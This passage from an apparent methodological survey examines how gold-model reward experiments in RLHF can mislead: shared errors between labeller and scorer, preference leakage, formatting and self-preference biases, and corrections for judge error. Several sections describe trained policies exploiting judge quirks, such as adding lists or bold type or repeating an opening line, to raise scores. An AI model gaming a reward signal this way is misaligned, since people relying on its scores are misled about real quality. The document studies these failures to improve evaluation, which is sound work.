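In the throat swabs from Darwin, culture was positive for 24 patients, and the molecular test was positive for the same 24 and 25 more. Suppose the researchers had counted a patient as infected whenever either test was positive (they did not). The reference would then have listed exactly the 49 patients whom the molecular test flagged, giving that test a sensitivity and specificity of 100% and culture a sensitivity of 49%. These figures would have been the same even if all 25 extra positives had been mistakes.

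An experiment that uses one gold model as both labeller and scorer has a similar weakness. In incorporation bias the test's results enter the reference, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiment the reference labelled the data used to train the methods it later scored. This is an analogy, since the medical term doesn't strictly cover such a case. The overlap is also less complete than in the Darwin example, because the gold model labels one set of responses and scores another. If it misjudges one chemistry answer in the training data, that mistake is unlikely to raise a policy's score on new prompts, but a general tendency to overrate confident answers carries over easily.

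Because every method gets the same labels, the comparison is fair if a method that is good at learning the gold model's preferences is equally good at learning people's. But some of the gold model's quirks may be much easier to learn than real quality is. Bold type, for instance, is easier to produce than a correct proof. If so, a method that is especially quick to pick up easy patterns would do better under the gold model than it would with human labels.

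### A case where the gold model resembles one side

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of judge for training a policy to write short stories, a task with no answer key. Both are language models that read two responses and name the better one. An Answer-Only judge gives just the verdict, while a Thinking judge writes out its reasoning first.

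The researchers started with pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs and used it as the gold model. To reduce the compute needed for evaluation, they made it Answer-Only. The gold model then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, which the researchers used to train the proxies, smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used each proxy to train a policy with an online version of DPO. The gold model then compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its judgments into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means about a 64% chance of winning.

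Thinking judges predicted the gold model's labels more accurately at every size, but Answer-Only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The Answer-Only lead averaged 126 points across all eight, which means about a 67% chance of winning. When the researchers resampled the comparisons, only five of the eight gaps were clearly above zero, and resampling doesn't account for the variation from training each policy again.

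The gold model had more in common with the Answer-Only judges than with the Thinking judges. Every model in the study came from the Qwen3 family, but only the Answer-Only judges also shared the gold model's output format and its training method, supervised fine-tuning. The Thinking judges were trained with reinforcement learning. This looks a lot like the situation in which Menten and Lesaffre found strong bias, with one side closer to the reference than the other.

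Raychev and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned judge may revert to the preferences of its original model when it reads stories unlike the ones it was trained on. If the Answer-Only judges and the gold model revert to the same preferences, part of the measured advantage could reflect that similarity rather than human taste. They call this a hypothesis that their data don't test. They propose comparing the gold model with the 32-billion-parameter model it was fine-tuned from, on human stories and on stories from early and late in policy training.

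In a small check, a second judge, a much larger Qwen3 model, compared the best stories from the two kinds of training on 40 prompts in each of two settings. It preferred the Answer-Only stories in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%). The gold model's ratings imply that those stories should win about 69% and 82% of the time in the same two settings. Some shrinkage is expected, because the gold model's own scores determined which snapshots to compare and the second judge followed different instructions. Even so, the check provides little support for a large advantage. It also doesn't settle the question of shared preferences, because the second judge is another Answer-Only Qwen3 model. But if model family and format fully explained the gold model's preference for Answer-Only stories, the second judge might be expected to agree with it more clearly than it did.

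Some evidence goes against a simple explanation based on shared errors. On human-written stories, the Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often. In a separate experiment, a Thinking judge from partway through training matched 79.2% of the gold model's labels, yet it trained a better policy than a later version that matched 82.3%. Closer imitation of the gold model on familiar text therefore doesn't guarantee a higher score. If shared errors explain the result, they must occur mostly on the new stories that the policies write.

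Those new stories give some reason to doubt the gold model's ratings. In one setting where Answer-Only training won, when the policy's rating peaked, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The gold model processes only one prompt at a time, so it can't detect repetition that a person reading several of the stories would quickly notice.

The study's results can also be used to check whether judges share the gold model's errors. On the same 1,000 held-out pairs, the gold model agreed with the Reddit votes 79% of the time, and a Thinking judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold model 83.2% of the time. If the votes are correct, a judge whose errors were independent of the gold model's could have agreed with it on at most 79% of pairs. The gold model was wrong on 210 pairs and the judge disagreed with it on only 168, so the judge must have repeated at least 42 of the gold model's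 mistakes. If the judge was also right 79% of the time, both were wrong on 126 pairs, compared with an expected 44 if their errors were independent.

This argument treats the votes as the truth and assumes that both percentages count all 1,000 pairs. But votes are a rough guide to a story's quality. If they are wrong at random in more than about 6% of pairs, the gold model's real accuracy is above 83.2%, and the two figures no longer prove that the errors are shared. The judge was trained on the gold model's labels, so it would be surprising if it had learned none of the gold model's errors, but we can't tell from the figures how many it learned.

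### Common pretraining

Reward models trained on separate labels can still share errors, because they may start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured this by pretraining five language models that differed only in random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out pairs. For the largest size, accuracy on a summarisation task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

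The reward models differed much more when choosing the best of 64 summaries. Two from the same pretraining run chose the same summary 43% of the time, and two from different runs did so 26% of the time. Random choices would match less than 2% of the time. When one reward model chose the summary, others from the same run scored it an average of 1.96 points above a single random summary, while those from different runs scored it 1.68 points above. A reference model from the same run would therefore have made the gain look about 17% larger than one from a different run. Even the models from different runs shared an architecture, a source of pretraining text and the preference data, so 1.68 may also be too high.

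Eisenstein and colleagues also scored their policies with two larger evaluators. They had fine-tuned one on the same preference data as the reward models. The other, Google's PaLM 2, was not trained on that data, and its scores showed more overoptimisation. They concluded that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models can overestimate how well a policy does. Most gold-model experiments link the evaluator and the proxies even more closely, because the gold model generates the proxies' training labels.

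All the reward models shared some errors. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of responses were lists. Policies trained against three of the five reward models came to write lists about half the time, as did a policy trained against the average of all five. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. Averaging removes independent errors, but if the reward models share a bias, the policy converges on whatever that bias favors.

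### Models from the same family

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether hundreds of models made the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. On this second leaderboard, the overlap was about 7 points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a stronger gold model from another company therefore reduces shared errors less than one might hope.

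Part of this overlap probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. The measure also doesn't carry over directly to preferences, because a pair of responses has only one wrong answer, so two judges who are both wrong always agree. For pairs, we need to know how often both judges are wrong at once. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on a measure that works for this case. It calculates how far two models' agreement exceeds what independent errors would produce, as a fraction of the largest possible excess. The value is zero if their errors are independent and one if they always agree. If the 4-billion-parameter judge in the story-writing study was as accurate as its gold model, the value for those two models was about 0.5.

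Both teams then looked at what happens when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used the answers of each company's most accurate model as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

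Goel and colleagues found a case in which the ranking reversed. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judged, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers to hard questions were correct. It marked 71% of answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as correct, and 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, scored with an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%. The change of format may account for some of the difference. But across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

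These studies used questions with correct answers, so errors were easy to identify. They didn't measure the size of the effect for preferences between two acceptable answers. The effect could be larger there because judgments of style are less constrained, but that needs separate evidence.

### Training data from the judge or its relatives

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published test of using one model as both labeller and scorer. Three large models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each "teacher" model's answers, then had the teachers compare the students. Their leakage score measures how much better a student does under its own teacher than under the rival student's teacher. For two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% would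 mean that a student wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the rival's teacher does.

That was the average score for GPT-4o and Gemini with a 7-billion-parameter student. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so using one model as both teacher and judge is risky but doesn't always produce a measurable bias. The bias was also smaller when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. In a follow-up with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the score fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they came from older series in the same families.

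The bias also depended on the training method, and this matters more for rankings. It was 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning, in which the student imitated the teacher's answers, and 5.2% for DPO, in which the teacher only chose between two of the student's own answers. When the student only saw a few of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt, the bias was −2.7%. One likely reason is that a teacher's text carries more of its style than its choices do. A researcher who used the teacher as the gold model to compare these methods would give supervised fine-tuning a much larger bonus than DPO.

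DPO on the teacher's choices is the case most like a standard gold-model experiment, and its score is small. If two students are evenly matched, each wins about 53% of comparisons under its own teacher and 47% under the other. But differences between alignment methods are also often only a few points. The score comes from one pair of teachers and varied between the two benchmarks, at 7.7% and 2.7%.

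Much of the bias seems to come from style. The teachers could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart identified which one had written an answer 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style while keeping the content, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

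### Formatting and length

Some shared preferences are visible on the page. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took responses that contained bold type, lists or emojis and made copies without them. They then asked seven judges to choose between the two versions, with 200 pairs for each pattern. An unbiased judge would choose the decorated version about half the time. These are the results for five of the seven, all of them models from 2024 or earlier:

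| Judge | Bold type | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Most of the judges were strongly biased towards bold type, so replacing one with another would usually leave that bias in place. Their biases on emojis differed. With Skywork-Critic as the gold model, a method that added emojis to its answers would win nearly every comparison between otherwise equal answers, but with FsfairX it would lose most of them.

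Some of this may reflect what people like. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, winning responses were about 20% longer than losing ones, and people also favoured bold type and lists. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and in a large set of its verdicts the winners were 36% longer. An error in the gold model can be an exaggerated version of a real human preference, which makes it harder to spot than a preference that people don't share at all. People can also make the same mistakes as each other. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that annotators who must check whether a text satisfies certain constraints can come to favour evasive answers.

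A reward model learns such biases from very little data. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on data without lists, it scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. This rose to 77.5% after they added pairs in which the version with a list was always preferred, amounting to 0.7% of the data. DPO then made the bias worse, producing policies that used more bold type and more lists than the model they started from. A policy can add a list to almost any answer, which is a much easier way to raise its score than improving the content.

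### Preference for a model's own answers

Many studies report that language models favour their own answers when acting as judges. The usual test takes questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and measures how often the judge still votes for its own. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that this test is flawed because a judge that got a question wrong may also not know enough to grade it, so it may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

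As a control, they had the judge also compare the rival's answer to each of these questions with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model. They counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge chose its own answer over the rival's than it chose the other model's. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the bias that the older test measured remained, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. When judging summaries of news articles, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than it favoured other models' inferior summaries.

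The errors that this control removes are mostly harmless to a ranking of methods, because they help any weak answer and so tend to cancel. The errors that remain can distort the ranking, and for some large models they are substantial. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 points more than for other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was 23 points.

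The control also has limits. If some of the other models were relatives of the judge, and the judge favoured them too, the subtraction would hide part of the family bias that both Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found. In a gold-model experiment, the policy is usually smaller than the gold model and often related to it, so family bias is the greater concern. On tasks without a correct answer, Roytburg and colleagues had to use other language models to decide which responses were worse, and any mistakes those models share with the judge would affect the measurement.

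## Whether results under a gold model carry over to human feedback

Shared errors can reverse a ranking, but the examples so far don't show how often they do. The most direct test is to run the same comparison with a gold model and with people, and see whether the methods rank in the same order.

### AlpacaFarm trains every method twice

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, ran an early version of this test from end to end. They wanted to let researchers develop methods cheaply on simulated labels before training on human ones. They used a pool of 13 simulated annotators instead of a single gold model, and made the annotators by giving different prompts to three OpenAI models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older Davinci003).

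Every method started from the same LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers ("SFT 10k", for supervised fine-tuning). For the simulated half of the test, the pool labelled pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and the team flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The pool, now without flips, then scored the trained policies. For the human half, crowdworkers did both jobs. The scores are win rates against Davinci003 on 805 instructions, with a standard error of about 1.7 points for most systems:

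| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4* | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT* | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT 52k | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001* | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B* | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The team did not train the systems marked with a star, so both columns show scores for the same model. Expert iteration fine-tunes a policy on its own best-of-n responses, Binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the winning responses, and SFT 52k was trained on more example answers but no preferences.

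The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two halves over eleven systems and lists both win rates for ten of them. Among the systems the team trained, the correlation is 0.94.

Two neighbouring pairs are ordered differently in the two columns. The pool preferred SFT 52k to SFT 10k, while people preferred SFT 10k. The pool also put ChatGPT 14.6 points above PPO, while people put PPO 2.2 points ahead. Dubois and colleagues don't regard either as a major mistake, since they wouldn't expect such a small model to be much better than ChatGPT. They had also told ChatGPT to keep its answers short, and both kinds of judge preferred long ones. They may well be right, and the 2.2-point gap is within the margin of error, but they are trusting the simulator over people in a study meant to test the simulator against people.

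### What a correlation of 0.98 can show

Much of the correlation comes from systems that clearly differ in quality, such as GPT-4 and a LLaMA model with no fine-tuning. If the pool had ranked PPO, best-of-1024 and expert iteration in reverse order and everything else correctly, the correlation over the ten systems would still have been 0.89.

The six trained systems are a harder test, but with so few of them the result is fragile. SFT 10k and Binary FeedME are 0.1 points apart in the simulation, and if Binary FeedME had scored 0.2 points higher, the correlation would have dropped from 0.94 to 0.83. PPO led best-of-1024 by 1.8 points in the simulation, about one standard error. The human ranking had the same order, but the simulated scores alone were weak evidence for it. DPO tied with PPO at 46.8%, but the team didn't train a DPO policy on human labels, so we don't know which method people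 would prefer.

The human experiments also depended on the simulated ones. The team left out two methods that had done badly in development and used the simulation to choose the range of training settings for human data. If the simulator had underrated a good method, the study could have missed it. The team also dropped one crowdworker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which probably made the human feedback look slightly more like the simulator's.

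A ranking of methods can carry over to human feedback even when the gains of policies trained in simulation don't. In the simulation, PPO gained about ten points over SFT 10k. When people judged the best PPO policy trained on simulated labels, it won 43% of comparisons, one point less than SFT 10k. PPO did well when the team retrained it on human labels, but deploying the policy trained in simulation would have brought no improvement over SFT 10k.

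### An annotator that agreed with people but misled about methods

Dubois and colleagues also tried a simpler simulator, a single GPT-4 annotator with one fixed prompt. It agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers about 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. By the usual measure, then, GPT-4 was about as good a judge as a person.

The team then optimised policies harder and harder against proxies trained on each kind of label. With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell, which is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured. The noisy pool of 13 annotators gave a similar curve. With the single GPT-4 annotator, the win rate didn't fall, and best-of-1024 finished far ahead of PPO, whereas PPO was ahead by 4.4 points in the human data. A researcher using the GPT-4 annotator would have chosen the wrong method and concluded that it was safe to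 optimise much further.

The likely reason is that GPT-4 was too consistent. Dubois and colleagues found that a single judgment differed from the majority of three others from the same source 35% of the time for people and 10% of the time for GPT-4. Consistent labels are easy to learn, so the proxy made fewer mistakes for a policy to exploit. Best-of-1024 always takes the response the proxy scores highest out of 1,024, so it depends heavily on the proxy and benefits most when the proxy is unusually accurate.

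Random noise in the scoring does not change how the methods rank, but noise in the training labels can, because some methods optimize more strongly against the proxy reward model than others.

Further tests support this explanation. The pool of 13 annotators without flipped labels showed no overoptimisation with best-of-n either, so the flips were mainly responsible for the effect. The team tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the smallest share that produced overoptimisation. The match with the human curve is less impressive because they tuned the simulator to reproduce it. The match also doesn't prove that human inconsistency causes overoptimisation in the human data, because people's disagreements are unlikely to be as random as the simulated flips. Even after this tuning, PPO's best penalty for moving away from the starting policy was ten times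 larger with human labels than with simulated ones.

A judge can therefore agree with people on individual pairs without ranking methods faithfully, and the reverse is also possible. *Judging the Judges* (2024) tested judges on questions where people largely agree about the answer. Some simple judges, including a program that only checked whether the expected words appeared in the answer, ranked models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, despite agreeing with people much less often. A crude judge can rank well if it makes mistakes equally often for every model.

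### The spectrum effect

Researchers usually measure a gold model's accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs that people have judged. They then use the gold model on new pairs, written by policies trained to score highly on a reward model. The gold model's accuracy on these new pairs may be quite different.

Medicine has a similar problem, the spectrum effect, in which a test's sensitivity and specificity vary between groups of patients. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how it arises. Many diseases come in degrees, and doctors draw a line between ill and healthy. A small measurement error can move a patient near the line to the wrong side but makes no difference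 to someone far from it, so a test does worse in a group with many borderline patients. Other conditions can also cause a positive result. For example, a blood marker for heart failure also rises in kidney failure.

In one hypothetical example, a doctor is choosing a test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. A second study tests the general population and finds 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have an infection, a positive result is right 78% of the time according to the first study's figures and 50% according to the second's. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.94 in the first study and 0.64 in the second, although the test is the same. Differences between real studies can also be large. According to *Diagnostic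 Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, MRI scans looked far more accurate at finding ruptured breast implants in studies that included patients with symptoms.

None of these papers discusses reward models, but both mechanisms have counterparts in them. The gap in quality between two responses corresponds to how far a patient is from the line. If a gold model measures that gap with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one point, it will pick the better response 98% of the time when the true gap is two points, but only 69% of the time when it is half a point. A gold model that does well on obvious pairs may therefore be much less reliable when comparing two good policies whose responses are nearly equal in quality.

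Some benchmarks resemble the study with orthopaedic patients. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, includes pairs of correct and buggy versions of the same code. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that artificially damaged responses don't represent what a reward model is given during training.

The second mechanism, false positives from something that resembles the condition, is worse for language models than for patients, because patients don't change their blood chemistry to suit a test, while optimisation searches for whatever triggers high scores. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats overoptimisation as a problem of this kind, arising from a mismatch between the responses a reward model learned from and those it later scores. Its method reduces the problem by repeatedly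 retraining the reward model, giving more weight to old examples that the current policy would be likely to produce. The paper's argument concerns proxies, but a gold model trained on human judgments of older responses has the same weakness. A standard gold-model experiment can't reveal this weakness because it treats the gold score as true by definition.

A judge's accuracy doesn't always collapse during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a judge against an answer key throughout training, using 25,600 of the policy's responses per run. The judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge. The test covered one small model on tasks with definite answers. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so a team would have to ask people to judge responses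 from each stage of training.

### Ten reward models take turns as gold

Changing the gold model should show how much the conclusions depend on it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs.

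For each combination, they measured the proxy's accuracy, or how often it agreed with the gold model on RewardBench pairs. They also measured "policy regret", which compares the gain in gold score from optimising against the proxy with the gain from optimising against the gold model.

| Measure of association | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
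| Kendall rank correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |

For PPO, a Kendall correlation of 0.47 means that the more accurate of two proxies gave the better policy in only about 73% of comparisons, compared with about 83% for best-of-n. Accuracy predicts policy quality less well for PPO, probably because PPO moves the policy further from the responses on which the researchers measured accuracy.

Testing the proxies on responses written by the model about to be optimised didn't consistently improve predictions. The quality of the responses in the test pairs mattered more than which model had written them. For PPO, the most useful pairs were those in which the better response ranked near the top. This fits the spectrum effect. Heavy optimisation produces responses that score highly under the gold model, so the proxy needs to be accurate on such responses.

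Changing the gold model could also change whether overoptimisation appeared. The gold score hardly fell as best-of-n optimised harder against the proxies when the gold model was the one trained on clean labels, but it fell for nearly every proxy when the gold model was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped.

These ten reward models began from the same starting model and, apart from the flips, used the same training data, so swapping one for another is a weak test. They probably share many errors that no such swap could reveal. The experiment also included no human judgments, so it can't show which of the two gold models gave more realistic results.

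### Which reward models train policies that people like

Frick and colleagues had people judge policies trained with different reward models. They used nine popular reward models to label responses from Llama 3.1 8B, trained one policy on each set of labels with DPO, and put all nine policies on Chatbot Arena without revealing their names. Over six days, users cast 12,190 votes on these policies and a few unmodified models. The team converted the votes into scores, and the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178.

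They could then ask which properties of a reward model, measured beforehand on other human votes, predict a good policy. Two are especially relevant here. Accuracy is how often the reward model picks the response that the voter picked. Ranking correlation is how closely the reward model's ranking of 20 well-known language models matches the human ranking. The first two columns of figures are for difficult prompts, as reported in the team's own summary, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*:

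| Reward model | Accuracy | Ranking correlation | Human score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
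| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Skywork Gemma ranked the 20 language models almost exactly as people did, but the policy trained with it scored slightly below its starting model. OffsetBias had the worst ranking correlation of the nine reward models, yet produced one of the better policies. In these figures, the policy's human score has a correlation of 0.71 with the reward model's accuracy and −0.05 with its ranking correlation. Frick and colleagues found the same pattern across other kinds of prompts. Scores on RewardBench were negatively correlated with the human results.

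With only nine reward models, the 95% intervals are wide and overlap. The interval around 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.93, and the one around −0.05 from about −0.7 to 0.6. The policies were also close in quality. The best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes, and the four that scored below the original model did so by less than the margin of error. The team used only one starting model and one method, and they warn that PPO might need different qualities in a reward model.

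Their summary suggests that accuracy matters more for training and ranking correlation more for evaluation. A gold model has to do both jobs, so one validation figure isn't enough to justify its use. Neither figure directly measures how well the gold model can distinguish between the policies in a methods comparison. Those policies usually share a starting model and may differ by only a few points, whereas the 20 language models came from many companies and differed widely in quality.

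### Checking the result with a second judge

The easiest check is to rescore the trained policies with a different judge, without retraining them. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* calls a policy "hacked" if its score rises under the gold model but falls under GPT-4. Such a policy has probably learned something specific to the gold model.

The test can miss a bias that both judges share. If both overrate lists, a policy can add lists and improve under both while people like it less. A fall under GPT-4 could also come from GPT-4's own biases. The two judges may also disagree about which method is better. In one of the study's experiments, splitting the labelling budget evenly across three rounds of training had a win rate of 19.6% under the gold model, against 19.4% for weighting it towards the early rounds. Under GPT-4 the order was reversed, with 13.1% for the even split and 13.5%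 for the early weighting. With about 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of more than one point, so neither gap is good evidence of a real difference. Both judges ranked the budget weighted towards later rounds last.

Researchers often choose a second judge that is closely related to the first. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), which proposes a method for learning from rankings of several responses, took its training labels from one company's reward model and its scores from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. That separation is sensible, but the paper checked the scores with another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini.

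Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured what such checks are worth. Five recent language models judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems, and Han and Kim compared each judge's ranking with the one from human votes on the same comparisons. Nine systems form 36 pairs:

| Judge | Kendall correlation with the human ranking | Pairs in the wrong order |
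|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

The two larger Claude models did worse than the small one, so picking the strongest available model as the gold model would not have helped. Han and Kim suggest, without testing it, that stronger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

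Collecting more verdicts from the same judge often didn't help. In the 23 pairs where people clearly preferred one system, Opus failed to settle on that system in 8 and Luna in 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Some errors were related to which company had made the system. Opus and Sonnet ranked an older Claude model fourth, while people ranked it seventh. But Haiku marked Claude models down, and Luna, made by OpenAI, strongly favoured them, so avoiding judges made by the same company as the system wouldn't have removed the problem.

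Han and Kim also tested the rule of trusting a conclusion only if judges from two companies reach it. Luna alone reached a clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on 7. Requiring Haiku to agree left 8 conclusions, of which 7 were right. The rule did not help with the two good judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, which were each right on 22 of the 23 pairs and wrong on the same one. A second judge can reveal that the first is bad, but someone without human votes can't tell whether two judges agree because they are right or because they share an error.

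These were finished products from several companies, and each comparison had a single vote from one user. Other studies vary in what they find:

- *BenGER* (2026) scored 12 systems on German legal problems with six judges. Some judges were stricter than others, but they kept the systems in much the same order.
- *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared search systems. Human judgments put a set of specially constructed rankers above all those based on language models, and language-model judges reversed the order.
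- *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) is closer to a comparison of methods, because it applied several alignment strategies to the same two base models. Its judges agreed only weakly about individual responses. On a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement, most results were between 0.1 and 0.45.

A benchmark's agreement with human rankings can also weaken over time. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared automatic benchmarks with the human ranking of 23 models on Chatbot Arena. All of the alignment benchmarks had lower correlations than their creators had reported at release. The drop was especially large for AlpacaEval, which grew out of AlpacaFarm.

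### Swapping the labeller as well as the scorer

Scoring the policies with a second judge doesn't change the fact that they learned from the first gold model's labels. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) changed the training data instead, by replacing the evaluator or instructions used to select examples. The new selections overlapped with the original by 71% to 85%, and the trained policies' benchmark scores barely changed, so the choice of labeller made little difference, at least for this method.

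Repeating the whole experiment with a new gold model seems more thorough, but it can reproduce the same mistake. Suppose method A is especially quick to pick up any labeller's quirks. It will then do well whenever the same model labels and scores, whichever model that is. A crossed design, which none of the studies in this section ran in full, would separate the two roles. Two gold models each label a training set, the researchers train both methods on both sets, and each gold model scores all four policies. With invented figures, the results might be:

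| | Gold model 1 scores | Gold model 2 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gold model 1 labels | A leads by 7 points | B leads by 2 points |
| Gold model 2 labels | B leads by 1 point | A leads by 6 points |

A would have won two complete experiments, one with each gold model. The other two cells show that A's lead depends on using the same model in both roles. The leakage study by Li and colleagues used a similar comparison.

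The crossed design can't detect errors that both gold models make, such as the preference for bold type that most judges share. Finding those errors requires human judgments. AlpacaFarm paid crowdworkers $242 to judge one policy on 805 instructions, or about 30 cents per comparison. Detecting a five-point gap with a perfect judge takes 1,500 prompts per policy, which would cost about $900 for two methods at that price. The real cost would be higher because crowdworkers make mistakes.

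## Correcting scores when the gold model's error rates are known

Researchers can use a few hundred human judgments to correct a reported win rate as well as to check a ranking. If people judge some of the same response pairs as the gold model, comparing their answers with the model's shows how often it errs in each direction. Researchers can then use those error rates to estimate the true win rate from the reported one.

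### Working backwards from a reported win rate

The reported win rate $p$ depends on the true win rate $t$ and on the gold model's sensitivity and specificity. Solving that formula for $t$ gives

$$\hat{t} = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results. The numerator subtracts $1-Sp$ from the reported win rate, because a policy would get a win rate of $1-Sp$ even if people never preferred its responses. Dividing by the denominator, Youden's J, undoes the shrinkage that the gold model's errors cause. If the sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, a reported win rate of 0.56 becomes $(0.56 + 0.8 - 1)/0.6 = 0.60$, which is the true rate in the earlier example.

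With these error rates, a policy that people always preferred would score 0.80 and one that they never preferred would score 0.20. If a policy scored 0.85 on a large sample, the formula would return an impossible win rate of 108%, a sign that the error rates are wrong for that policy.

Dividing by J also magnifies random error. On 1,000 prompts, a reported win rate of 0.56 has a 95% margin of about 3.1 points either way. The correction widens that margin to 5.1 points, even if the error rates are known exactly. If J were 0.146, the value assumed earlier for the public reward model in *DualEval* on coding, the margin would be about 21 points.

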